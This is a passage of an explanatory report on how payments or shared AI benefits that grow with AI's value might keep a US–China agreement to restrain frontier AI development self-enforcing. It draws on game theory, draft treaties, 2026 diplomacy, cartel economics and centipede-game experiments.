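# Cooperation dividends for AI restraint that grow with AI's value

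## Why restraint becomes harder to keep as AI becomes more valuable

A cooperation dividend is a benefit that a state receives only while it keeps to a restraint agreement. In a restraint agreement, states hold back dangerous AI development by limiting or pausing some kind of AI work, such as training models above a certain size. Writers on the subject mostly have the United States and China in mind, because most of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) work in one of those two countries. As of December 2026 they appear to have no restraint agreement with each other, so the case for a dividend rests on game theory, experiments and older agreements in other fields.

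A dividend is meant to counter temptation, which is what a state would gain by breaking the agreement while the other side still keeps it. A secret or sudden return to the restricted development is called a breakout. No court can compel Washington or Beijing to stop a training run, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it does better that way. This is hard with AI because the temptation keeps growing. If a year's head start is worth twice as much in 2030 as in 2028, a breakout is worth roughly twice as much too, and an incentive that was enough to keep a state in the deal in 2028 may be too small by 2030.

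A dividend can take three forms. An access dividend lets a member use AI models or computing power that another member controls. A revenue dividend gives each member a share of the income from AI. A joint-research dividend gives members the results of a shared research programme, for instance in medicine or AI safety. Each can be fixed in size or indexed, meaning its size is tied to some measure of AI's value.

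### The arithmetic of staying in

Game theorists treat an agreement like this as a repeated game, in which the same players choose each year whether to keep the deal or break it, and each can react to what the other did before. If the choice came only once, a state would gain by breaking the deal because it would never face the consequences. In a repeated game, the other side responds to a breach by stopping the dividend and dropping its own restraint, so the state that broke the deal loses the benefits of all the later years. A state keeps the deal when those future benefits outweigh the gain from breaking it now.

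The value a government places on those future benefits depends on its weight on next year, the fraction of next year's benefits that it counts today. This weight reflects both the government's patience and the chance that the agreement survives. Even a patient government will put a low weight on next year if it expects its rival's next leader to abandon the agreement.

Suppose a state values each year's benefits at nine tenths of the previous year's. A steady yearly benefit is then worth nine times its annual amount, because 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9. If the cooperation dividend is 10 units a year and the one-time gain from a breakout is 40, the state stays in, because the future dividends are worth 90. Now suppose AI's value doubles every year, and the gain from a breakout doubles with it, while the dividend stays at 10. In the second year the gain is 80, still less than 90.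 In the third year it is 160, and the state leaves.

If both states face these numbers, both can see that the deal will fail in year three, so neither has future dividends to lose by breaking it in year two, when the temptation is 80 units. The same reasoning applies to year one, so in strict logic the agreement collapses on the day it begins. Real governments do not know how fast AI's value will grow, and the chance that growth stalls gives them some reason to keep the deal. But when everyone expects AI's value to grow, a deal with a fixed dividend weakens long before the temptation exceeds that dividend.

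If the dividend doubles along with AI's value, the state gets 20 units in year two and 40 in year three. Even if growth stopped in year three, the future dividends would be worth 360 units against a temptation of 160, the same ratio as the 90 against 40 at the start. If the state expects growth to continue, the future dividends are worth even more, and the deal is stronger than it was at the start. So growth in AI's value need not weaken a restraint agreement. The agreement weakens when the temptation grows but the reward stays fixed, and an indexed dividend is meant to correct that mismatch.

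All of this assumes that the other side notices a breach and can still respond to it. A state that secretly breaks the agreement keeps collecting the dividend, so the loss that should deter it comes late or never. A breach that led to a permanent military or economic lead would be even harder to deter, because the rival may have nothing left to withhold. The temptation would then include the full value of that lead, and it is hard to imagine a yearly dividend that matches it. Restraint agreements devote so many pages to inspection for this reason.

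### Two proposals for restraint

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of the computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new models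 trained with about as much computation as ones the public could already download in 2025.

To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or that would defeat the inspections. People could keep using existing AI systems.

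Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. The United States would give up its technological lead, which they estimate at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. China would give up its chance to overtake and would accept the same inspections. In return, each government would get assurance that the other is not running a secret project, a seat on the two-member Executive Council that governs the agreement, and, most importantly, a lower chance of extinction.

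For a government that accepts MIRI's view of the danger, this last benefit may be enough. However valuable AI becomes, such a government would not be tempted by a breakout that would probably kill the people who launched it, so a dividend would add little. The case for a dividend concerns governments that doubt the danger, or that believe their own engineers could control AI that others could not, because they see themselves giving up more as AI becomes more valuable.

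MIRI's draft also shows how the temptation to cheat can grow even while everyone keeps the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that because algorithms and training data improve, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. A secret run that was barely worth the risk in the first year of a treaty could be well worth it in the fifth. The research ban therefore slows both AI progress and the growth of the reward for cheating. It is also the part that inspectors would find hardest to police, since a new idea about algorithms does not use electricity or need to be shipped.

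For countries other than the two leaders, the draft contains something like a dividend. In their account of the strategic situation, Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join with "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and using economic sanctions if those are not enough. That passage does not tie either benefit to AI's value. But even without such a link, access to infrastructure would become more valuable as people found more uses for AI, so it would match a growing temptation better than a fixed sum of money.

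In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not claim that events will follow it. In the scenario, each government gives up roughly ten years of progress in exchange for the other's restraint over the same period.

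Plan A differs from MIRI's draft in what it restricts. Readers who discussed the scenario with its authors described a world in which computing capacity keeps growing and drives most of the progress, while the two governments hold back improvements in algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wants research ideas to be "totally transparent to the public". Labs in both countries would lose their technical secrets, and each government would see what the other side's researchers know. This openness lowers suspicion, but it cannot serve as a cooperation dividend, because a state that broke the agreement could still read what everyone else published.

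A growing stock of chips increases the temptation to cheat, because each new data centre adds to what a state could gain from a breakout. Abundant hardware and held-back ideas also make a breakout faster. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a single easy breakthrough in algorithms would have a much larger effect in Plan A's world than in one that let algorithms advance and slowed the spread of chips. Another participant preferred the reverse arrangement, which he called "Plan A*", in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and accept slower algorithmic progress as a result. He guessed that this alone might give a delay of 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. By the logic of the repeated game, his version has a further advantage, because it limits the hardware that a cheating state would have ready.

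According to another reader, Plan A assumes the slowdown treaty will eventually fall apart and uses it to give safety research a head start. That is a reasonable use of a temporary deal, but the backward reasoning from the invented example still applies. The more confidently both governments can predict the year the deal will end, the less they stand to lose by leaving early, so a treaty holds better when its end date is uncertain.

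A commenter in the same discussion asked how the deal would survive if researchers found an algorithm so efficient that either government could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. It would survive only if both governments feared the technology enough to refuse it unilaterally, which he called "a significantly higher bar" than the fear needed for a deal that each side can check. A dividend could not help then, because a state that cheated undetected would keep receiving its payments.

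### Where diplomacy stands

Actual talks between the US and Chinese governments are far from either proposal. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify.

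The text mentions "benefits", but only as something to "exchange views" on. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set a limit at once, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed three subjects for the next exchange in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"): a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for more countries in the discussion. Sharing AI's benefits was not among them. Bessent expected the talks to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan,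 a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the same paper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in the third week of November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding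 limits how armed forces use AI but not how AI is developed, so it is not the kind of restraint agreement that matters for a dividend.

The dialogue's next session was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). It is uncertain whether the delegations met that day. Nothing in the agendas and official remarks before the session suggests a plan to share access, revenue or research. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 in the first half of December.

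American policy on access to computing power is moving the other way. On 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen opened, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent told CNBC that few orders had come in, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions leave Washington with much it could offer in exchange for restraint. They also give China a reason to build its own chips. As Trump said on his return, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Every success in doing so improves China's outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement.

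## Working out how large the dividend must be

If Washington decided to offer chips, or anything else, in exchange for Chinese restraint, its negotiators would need to know how much was enough. In the repeated game, the answer depends on four quantities: this year's temptation T, its annual growth rate g, the year's dividend d, and the weight w on next year. Once the agreement breaks down, both sides race, and the payoff from racing is set to zero. Other payoffs therefore measure how much better or worse a state does than in an open race.

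### The size condition

If the payer hands over each year's dividend at the end of the year, after inspectors have confirmed compliance, a state that breaks the agreement loses that year's payment and all later ones.

Take a fixed dividend first, and call the value of the whole stream of payments V. The stream consists of this year's payment plus an identical stream that starts a year later and counts for w times as much today. So V = d + wV, which gives V = d/(1 − w). The state stays in as long as

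d/(1 − w) ≥ T.

If w is 0.75, for example, the stream is worth four payments, so a fixed dividend must be at least a quarter of the temptation.

If the dividend grows at the same rate as the temptation, the stream that starts next year is larger by the factor 1 + g. Now V = d + w(1 + g)V, and the state stays in as long as

d/T ≥ 1 − w(1 + g).

The left-hand side is the dividend as a share of the temptation. Because d and T grow at the same rate, that share never changes, so if it is large enough in the first year, it is large enough in every later year. Growth also lowers the share the payer has to offer, because a state that breaks out today gives up dividends that would have kept growing.

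The second formula works only if w(1 + g) is below 1. Above that, each later payment counts for more today than the one before it, so the sum has no limit and the formula implies that any dividend, however small, is enough. For example, if a government has a weight of 0.9 and expects AI's value to double every year, w(1 + g) is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Since no real government values a promise infinitely, negotiators in such a case should assume that growth eventually slows and add up the payments year by year.

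### A worked example

Suppose w is 0.75, g is 20%, and the temptation is 40 units in year 0. A government might arrive at a w of 0.75 by counting next year's benefits at 95% of this year's and giving the agreement a 79% chance of lasting another year. The table compares a fixed dividend of 20 units a year with an indexed dividend that starts at 4. For the indexed dividend, w(1 + g) is 0.9, so the required share is 10% of the temptation, or 4 units in year 0.

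| Year | Temptation | Value of staying, fixed dividend of 20 | Indexed dividend that year | Value of staying, indexed, if growth continues | Value of staying, indexed, if growth stops that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 80 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 80 | 4.8 | 48.0 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 80 | 5.8 | 57.6 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 80 | 6.9 | 69.1 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 80 | 8.3 | 82.9 | 33.2 |
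| 5 | 99.5 | 80 | 10.0 | 99.5 | 39.8 |

The fixed dividend is worth twice the temptation in year 0, but the temptation overtakes it in year 4. The indexed dividend costs a fifth as much in year 0 and is still just large enough in every year.

If both governments look ahead, the fixed dividend cannot sustain restraint even until year 4, because the deal unravels backwards as in the earlier example. In year 3 a state has only that year's 20 units left to lose, against a temptation of 69. The temptation also exceeds the possible loss in every earlier year, including year 0, when it is 40 against 20.

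This unravelling also depends on a state being worse off complying alone than in a race. If so, a government that expects its rival to break out in year 3 does better by breaking out too. But if a government thought a two-sided race so dangerous that it would rather comply alone, it might hold back even while its rival cheated, and the unravelling would stop.

A larger fixed dividend only delays the problem. Suppose the payer offers 200 units a year, five times the initial temptation. The stream of payments is worth 800, and the temptation first exceeds that in year 17. But governments that look ahead will keep the deal only while a single year's payment is larger than the whole temptation. The payment is larger through year 8, when the temptation is 172, but not from year 9, when it reaches 206.

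### What happens if growth stops

The main weakness of the indexed dividend, shown in the last column of the table, is that it becomes too small if AI's value stops growing. The state can then no longer expect larger payments, so the stream is worth only four times the current payment, and the required share rises from 10% to 25%. An agreement designed for 20% growth would pay less than half of what was needed, when the temptation to break it was as large as it had ever been. If AI's value began to fall by 20% a year and the dividend fell with it, the required share would be 40%.

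The payer could insure against this by setting the dividend at 25% of the temptation from the start, or 10 units in year 0 instead of 4. The stream would then be worth two and a half times the temptation while growth continued, and still exactly the temptation if growth stopped. To cover a decline as well, the agreement could let the dividend rise with AI's value but never fall. These terms cost more, and whether anyone can afford them depends on how much the two sides together gain from the agreement.

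The weakness arises because much of the indexed dividend's value lies far in the future. The first five payments make up 76% of the fixed dividend's value but only 41% of the indexed dividend's. The other 59% depends on what some later government will do after year five, so the indexed dividend is more sensitive to any loss of trust. If a government lowers its weight on next year from 0.75 to 0.70, perhaps because the other country's opposition leader has promised to leave the agreement, the required share rises by a fifth for the fixed dividend (from 25% to 30%) and by three-fifths for the indexed one (from 10% to 16%).

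The dividend must also be larger when inspection is imperfect. If inspectors have only an even chance of catching a breach, and a state that isn't caught keeps collecting its payments, then a state that cheats expects to lose only half of its future payments. The dividend must therefore be twice as large to deter it. Better inspection and a larger dividend can substitute for each other up to a point, so negotiators should compare what each costs.

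### Cartels in booms and slumps

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high cannot take a cheating member to court, so they rely on the threat of a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, studied what happens to such a cartel when demand rises and falls. In their main model, every firm sees the current level of demand before it sets its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the entire market for one period, after which all the firms sell at cost forever and earn no profit.

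Demand in one period doesn't affect demand in the next, so a firm that cheats gives up the same future profits whether demand is high or low. But the gain from cheating grows with demand. Suppose four firms each earn 10 units. A firm that undercuts the others earns about 40, a gain of 30. If cheating would lose it future profits worth 36, it won't cheat. But if a boom raises each firm's cartel profit to 15, the gain from undercutting rises to 45, which is more than 36, so the firm cheats.

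The cartel in the model survives the boom by cooperating less. Its members cut the price until each firm earns only 12, which brings the gain from cheating back down to 36. Governments with a fixed dividend could do something similar by loosening the restrictions whenever the temptation to cheat rose, for instance by permitting larger training runs. But they would then restrain AI least when it was most valuable, which is probably also when it would be most dangerous.

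In the published version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner reported that the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices was consistent with their model. This went against economists' usual view that price wars break out in recessions, though they acknowledged in the working paper that one can also build models in which they do.

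The assumption that demand is unrelated from one period to the next fits AI badly, because AI's value has a trend. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms' expectations vary with the business cycle. They found that the gain from cheating is still largest in a boom, but collusion is hardest in a recession, because the future profits firms would lose by cheating are low. At the same level of demand, the cartel's price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

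The size condition has the same property. A temptation of 40 requires an indexed dividend of 4 when AI's value is rising by 20% a year, 10 when it is flat and 16 when it is falling by 20%. So a restraint agreement with an indexed dividend may be most at risk just after an AI boom ends, when a breakout is still very valuable but the promised payments have stopped growing.

In both of these models, payoffs are zero or close to it after cooperation breaks down. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* changes that assumption by limiting how much each firm can produce. If capacities are small enough, firms still profit during a price war, and they profit more when demand is high. Growth in demand can then reduce what a cheating firm loses, even while cartel profits are rising.

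This applies to AI because a state's outside option is likely to improve as AI becomes more valuable, and in China's case as its firms make better chips. The dividend has to beat that higher payoff. Suppose the improvement is worth 3 units a year in the worked example and grows at the same 20%. The indexed dividend then has to start at 7 units instead of 4. A payer that ties the dividend to AI's value but ignores the partner's outside option will pay too little, even though the dividend grows on schedule.

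### Paying later instead of sooner

An indexed dividend pays little at first and a lot later. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) derives the same pattern for a wide range of relationships. In its model, one party (the principal) keeps any current agreement but can decline to make a new one, while the other (the agent) can break the current agreement whenever it would benefit from doing so. Examples include an employer and a worker who might shirk, or a lender and a borrower who might default.

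Ray proved that every efficient agreement of this kind reaches the best possible terms for the agent after a finite time. If the employer starts with the stronger bargaining position, the worker gets almost no net benefit in the early years and works longer hours each year. Later the wage jumps, after which the worker gets the entire surplus.

Delaying a reward works because it deters cheating for longer. If a state is due a payment in year 0, the fear of losing it discourages a breach only in that year, whereas a payment due in year 3 discourages a breach in years 0 through 3. The payer gets more restraint for the same money, as long as the recipient believes the payment will come.

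Ray's result also suggests that the two sides could start with mild restrictions and tighten them as the dividend grows, just as the worker's hours rise during the early years. But the model is an optimistic guide for several reasons. The temptation in it does not grow. The principal can always be trusted to make the current payment, whereas nobody can compel Washington to make one. And once the agreement reaches its final stage, the principal gains nothing more from continuing.

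This last feature gives the payer a reason to leave. Ray considers an employer who could fire the senior worker and start again with a cheap new one. If this costs the employer nothing, the rising pay scale cannot survive. The cost of finding and training a replacement can deter the employer, and so can the prospect of losing other workers' trust. The United States could not replace China with another partner, so it would have less reason to drop an old agreement, but it could still demand new terms. Ray notes that if the parties bargain again in each period with the same relative strength, the payments can no longer drift towards the agent. A rising dividend therefore has to survive new administrations that object to paying more than their predecessors did.

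### What the payer can afford

The payer also needs a reason to stay in the agreement. It pays the dividend out of what it gains each year from its partner's restraint. What remains of that gain must meet the same condition as the dividend, measured against the payer's own temptation to break the agreement.

An indexed dividend can grow to exceed what the partner's restraint is worth to the leader, even if it is small at first. Suppose that restraint is worth a constant 15 units a year. A dividend that starts at 4 and grows by 20% a year reaches 17.2 in year 8, when the leader is paying more than it gets. A leader that looks ahead would leave before then. The arrangement works only if the leader's gain from the agreement also grows with AI's value, for example because more powerful AI makes a race more dangerous. Even then, the leader may stop paying if it comes to fear that the payments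 have made the partner too strong.

Both states' requirements have to fit within the total gains from cooperation. These are the gains the two states make together by keeping the agreement instead of racing, including a lower risk of catastrophe, money saved on development and the results of joint research. A payment from one state to the other redistributes these gains but doesn't add to them.

For example, suppose the laggard has the numbers from the worked example, so it needs at least 4 units in year 0. The leader faces a temptation of 60 units and puts a weight of 0.70 on next year, so it needs 16% of 60, or 9.6 units. If the agreement produces 20 units in year 0 and this amount grows along with the temptations, any division that gives the laggard between 4 and 10.4 units works. If the agreement produces only 12, no division works. If growth stops, the laggard needs 10 units and the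 leader needs 18, so even 20 units is not enough for both. The two governments would have to establish that a workable division exists before bargaining over the size of the dividend, but neither can observe the other's temptation directly.

### An agreement with a clock

In the cases so far, the temptation has grown because the prize has grown. It can also grow because a breakout becomes more likely to succeed, as it does in Plan A as the stock of chips expands. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026), an economics paper, analyzes this effect for a similar pause.

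The paper describes a leader and a laggard six months behind, who agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. In normal times the laggard gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer of those ideas remain as the laggard closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But computing capacity doubles every six months, so if the laggard starts cheating a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7. The capability gap stays the same until the cheating starts, so a government that watches only the gap will miss that the laggard could close it faster.

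The leader must discover the cheating and restart its own research before the laggard catches up. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 in an open race. If one country breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, both countries return to the open race.

With these payoffs, a successful breakout gains 2.2 over an open race and compliance gains 1.5, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%. More frequent inspection raises that chance, but it costs money, and no country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, the most inspection the countries will pay for gives a 32% chance of catching a breakout within 6.89 months. The laggard's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months once the pause has lasted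 18.9 months. The two countries can sustain cooperation until then, but afterwards the inspection needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

Cooperation lasts longer on better terms. In Gan's simulation, if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls by about a third. This makes cooperating more valuable and moves the projected end of cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. By then, less of the 36-month pause remains than a cheating laggard would need, so the model no longer applies, and the figure does not mean that cooperation fails in that month. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement cannot start at all.

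Matched safety research is a cooperation dividend in this model because each country benefits from it only while both comply. Gan keeps every payoff fixed, so the dividend does not grow with AI's value, but changing the payoffs in Gan's formulas shows the effect of growth. If the payoff from a successful breakout rises from 3.2 to 3.5, the last safe date moves from month 18.9 to about month 10. If the gain from cooperating also rises in the same proportion, the date instead moves to about month 22, because the larger gain makes more inspection worthwhile.

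A payment from the leader to the laggard can also help, because the laggard is the country close to cheating in this example. If the leader gives the laggard 0.2 of its payoff from cooperating, the date moves from month 18.9 to about month 26. If the payment is above roughly 0.24, the leader no longer has enough reason to cooperate, and the agreement fails from the start.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that the laggard always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that period also shrinks as computing capacity grows, and the leader needs only 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 without any payment. With a payment of 0.2, it would last only until about month 2, because the leader would then be the country most tempted to cheat, and the payment would tempt it further. To know whether a dividend helps, negotiators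 therefore have to work out which side is closer to leaving.

Gan's dates do not predict how long a real agreement would last. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and control. The results also change considerably with the assumptions. If the laggard has as much computing capacity as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so the two cannot sustain an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. If computing capacity doubles every three months, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

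Even where cooperation is possible, meeting the threshold only removes the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. In the model, being overtaken by the laggard is a decisive loss for the paused leader, although in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage of AI development first.

In Gan's model, countries decide once at each review date and cannot reward each other for a long record of compliance. Such rewards would make real cooperation easier. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder. Its general mechanism is more reliable than the specific dates it gives. If computing capacity grows during a pause, each side has less and less time to respond to a breakout, and a dividend that grows only as fast as AI's value will not make up for that.

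### Experiments with a growing prize

The formulas assume that governments calculate and look ahead. The backward reasoning that makes a fixed dividend collapse in year 0 is especially demanding, because each side must be sure the other will follow it to the end. Economists have tested how people behave in a similar situation, the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or to pass.

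*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the main version of the game that McKelvey and Palfrey tested in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). The two piles start at 40 cents and 10 cents, and every pass doubles both. If the first player takes at once, she gets 40 cents and the second player gets 10. If she passes and the second player takes, he gets 80 cents and she gets 20. If both players pass on all four moves, the first player gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60.

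Reasoning backward from the last move, the first player should take the 40 cents. The second player would rather take $3.20 on the last move than pass and get $1.60. Knowing this, the first player would take on the third move, and so on back to the first move.

Few people play this way. In the experiment, 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College played for cash. Each student played every opponent in the other role just once, so nobody could exploit what they had learned about a particular person. Only one student took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, reports that 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of higher-stakes games ended on the first move.

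Players still became more likely to take the money with each move as the prize grew, and most of the four-move games ended after one or two passes. Games later in a session also tended to end sooner, because students whose opponents had taken the money first learned to take it earlier.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the passing by supposing that players thought a few opponents might be altruists. A selfish player who believes an opponent may keep passing out of generosity may imitate an altruist for a while in order to take a larger pile later. As the model predicts, the students passed early and took more often as the pile grew.

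*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) tested this explanation by removing the growth in the total payoff. The game starts with two equal piles, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger one, so the total stays the same while the split becomes more unequal. An altruist has no reason to pass, because passing adds nothing to the total and an equal split is available on the first move. The experiment had nine sessions, three of them at the University of Iowa, with games of six or ten moves.

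Even so, more than half of the games continued past the first move. Generosity could not explain this. The model that fitted the data best assumes that people make mistakes and expect others to make them too, so some players pass hoping that a careless opponent will pass back.

Whether the pile grew still made a difference. With constant piles, players became much more likely to take the money after each pass, and all of the games ended early. With growing piles, 10% to 20% of the games that were longer or had higher stakes lasted until the final move. This is weak evidence that people cooperate for longer when cooperation increases what both can get, because the two experiments also differed in the opening split and the length of the games.

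In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, Cox and James (2015) repeated the experiment with variations. They found that a ten-second timer had at most a subtle effect, and that showing players the game as a clock or as a tree made little difference. So the display probably does not explain why players passed.

Governments differ from these students in ways that matter for a dividend. They have advisers who can do the backward reasoning for them, and they would play for the highest stakes only once, without the practice that taught the students to take the money sooner. Governments can also talk to each other, sign agreements and inspect each other, which the students could not do.

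The payoffs differ as well. In the growing version of the game, a first player who passes twice and then sees her opponent take the money on the fourth move gets 80 cents, twice what she would have got by taking it at the start. She does better by trusting for a while and losing than by never trusting at all. In a restraint agreement the opposite may be true, because a state whose rival breaks out after five years of growth in computing capacity could be much worse off than if it had raced from the beginning. That assumption made the fixed dividend unravel, and it did not hold in the students' game.

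The experiments give a reason to doubt that an agreement with a known weakness would collapse on its first day. Two governments could keep such a deal for some time if each thought there was a fair chance that the other would too. But the students took the money more often with every move, so the results give no reason to expect this goodwill to last as the prize grows. In the four-move game, the larger pile was always four times the smaller one, so the gain from taking grew as fast as the piles did. An indexed dividend of the minimum size would put governments in a similar position, because the reward for patience would grow no faster than the reward for cheating. If governments behave like the students, the payer would need to offer more than the minimum.

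## Choosing between money, use and knowledge

So far this report has measured the dividend in abstract units. A government offering one would also have to decide what to hand over. That choice affects whether the dividend grows with AI's value, whether the government can cut it off, and whether it helps the recipient prepare a breakout.

### What a leading state can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of sharing AI's benefits by the stage of AI production they come from. A state can share the resources that go into building AI: computing power, skilled people, data and information about training methods. It can share access to finished systems through an application, through an API (which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines), or by releasing a model's weights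 (the numbers that make up a trained model). Or it can share the financial proceeds, such as tax revenue or company profits.

Their report is mostly about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, but they also suggest that sharing could make a race less intense by making it less harmful to lose. A restraint agreement could offer the recipient money, use of the technology, or knowledge of how to make it. Rented computing power and API access are forms of use, while training methods are knowledge. A leading state could also offer military protection or a say in decisions about its most powerful models.

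Benefit sharing, such as giving another state monitored use of a medical model, leaves the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged, while power sharing shifts it. Examples of power sharing include handing over the weights of a frontier model, transferring offensive military technology, or granting a veto over how the leader deploys its AI. The line is blurry because a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

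A leader will prefer benefit sharing. But a rival that gives up its own frontier programme may fear that the leader will stop sharing once it is far enough ahead. Power sharing gives the rival something to fall back on, but it also gives the rival more to use in a breakout.

The table compares the main options.

| What the leader shares | Does its value rise with AI's value? | Can the leader stop it? | Does it help a breakout? |
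|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash payment | No | Yes | Somewhat, because money buys chips and staff |
| Share of AI profits | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, and more as profits grow |
| API access to current models | Yes, while they are better than free ones | Yes, at once | A little, if the models help with research |
| Rented computing power | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the provider checks how the recipient uses it |
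| Exported chips | Yes, until they become outdated | No | Yes |
| Model weights | Yes, until better models appear | No | Yes |
| Research methods | Yes, if the leader keeps adding new ones | Only future transfers | Yes, if the recipient has enough chips |

API access does well on all three counts, but its value depends on the alternatives. Dennis and colleagues observed in 2025 that most of the world could already download free models close to the frontier. If that remains true, access to the leader's models is worth only the difference in quality between them and the free ones. For a laggard with strong models of its own, the benefit of access could stay small even as AI's total value rises sharply.

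Dennis and colleagues point out that training methods are of limited use without the computing power to apply them. A leader would therefore be less likely to aid a breakout by sharing methods with a state whose chips are under inspection than with one that has large hidden data centres.

Sharing can also make a race more likely. A laggard that would have stayed out may decide to compete if the leader's help brings it close enough to win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a related danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which states use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In their model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Help that closes the gap could therefore lead the laggard to use the technology before it is safe.

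### A deal that pays in older discoveries

Knowledge looks like a poor dividend on these tests. The case for it comes from a game-theoretic model in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states that have renounced nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager describe the draft as preliminary, so its results may change.

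The model has two states, one of which starts with more AI knowledge. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 unit. Research may produce an ordinary advance, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. If both states have an advance, they split the benefit from it in every later period. If only one has it, that state gets the whole benefit.

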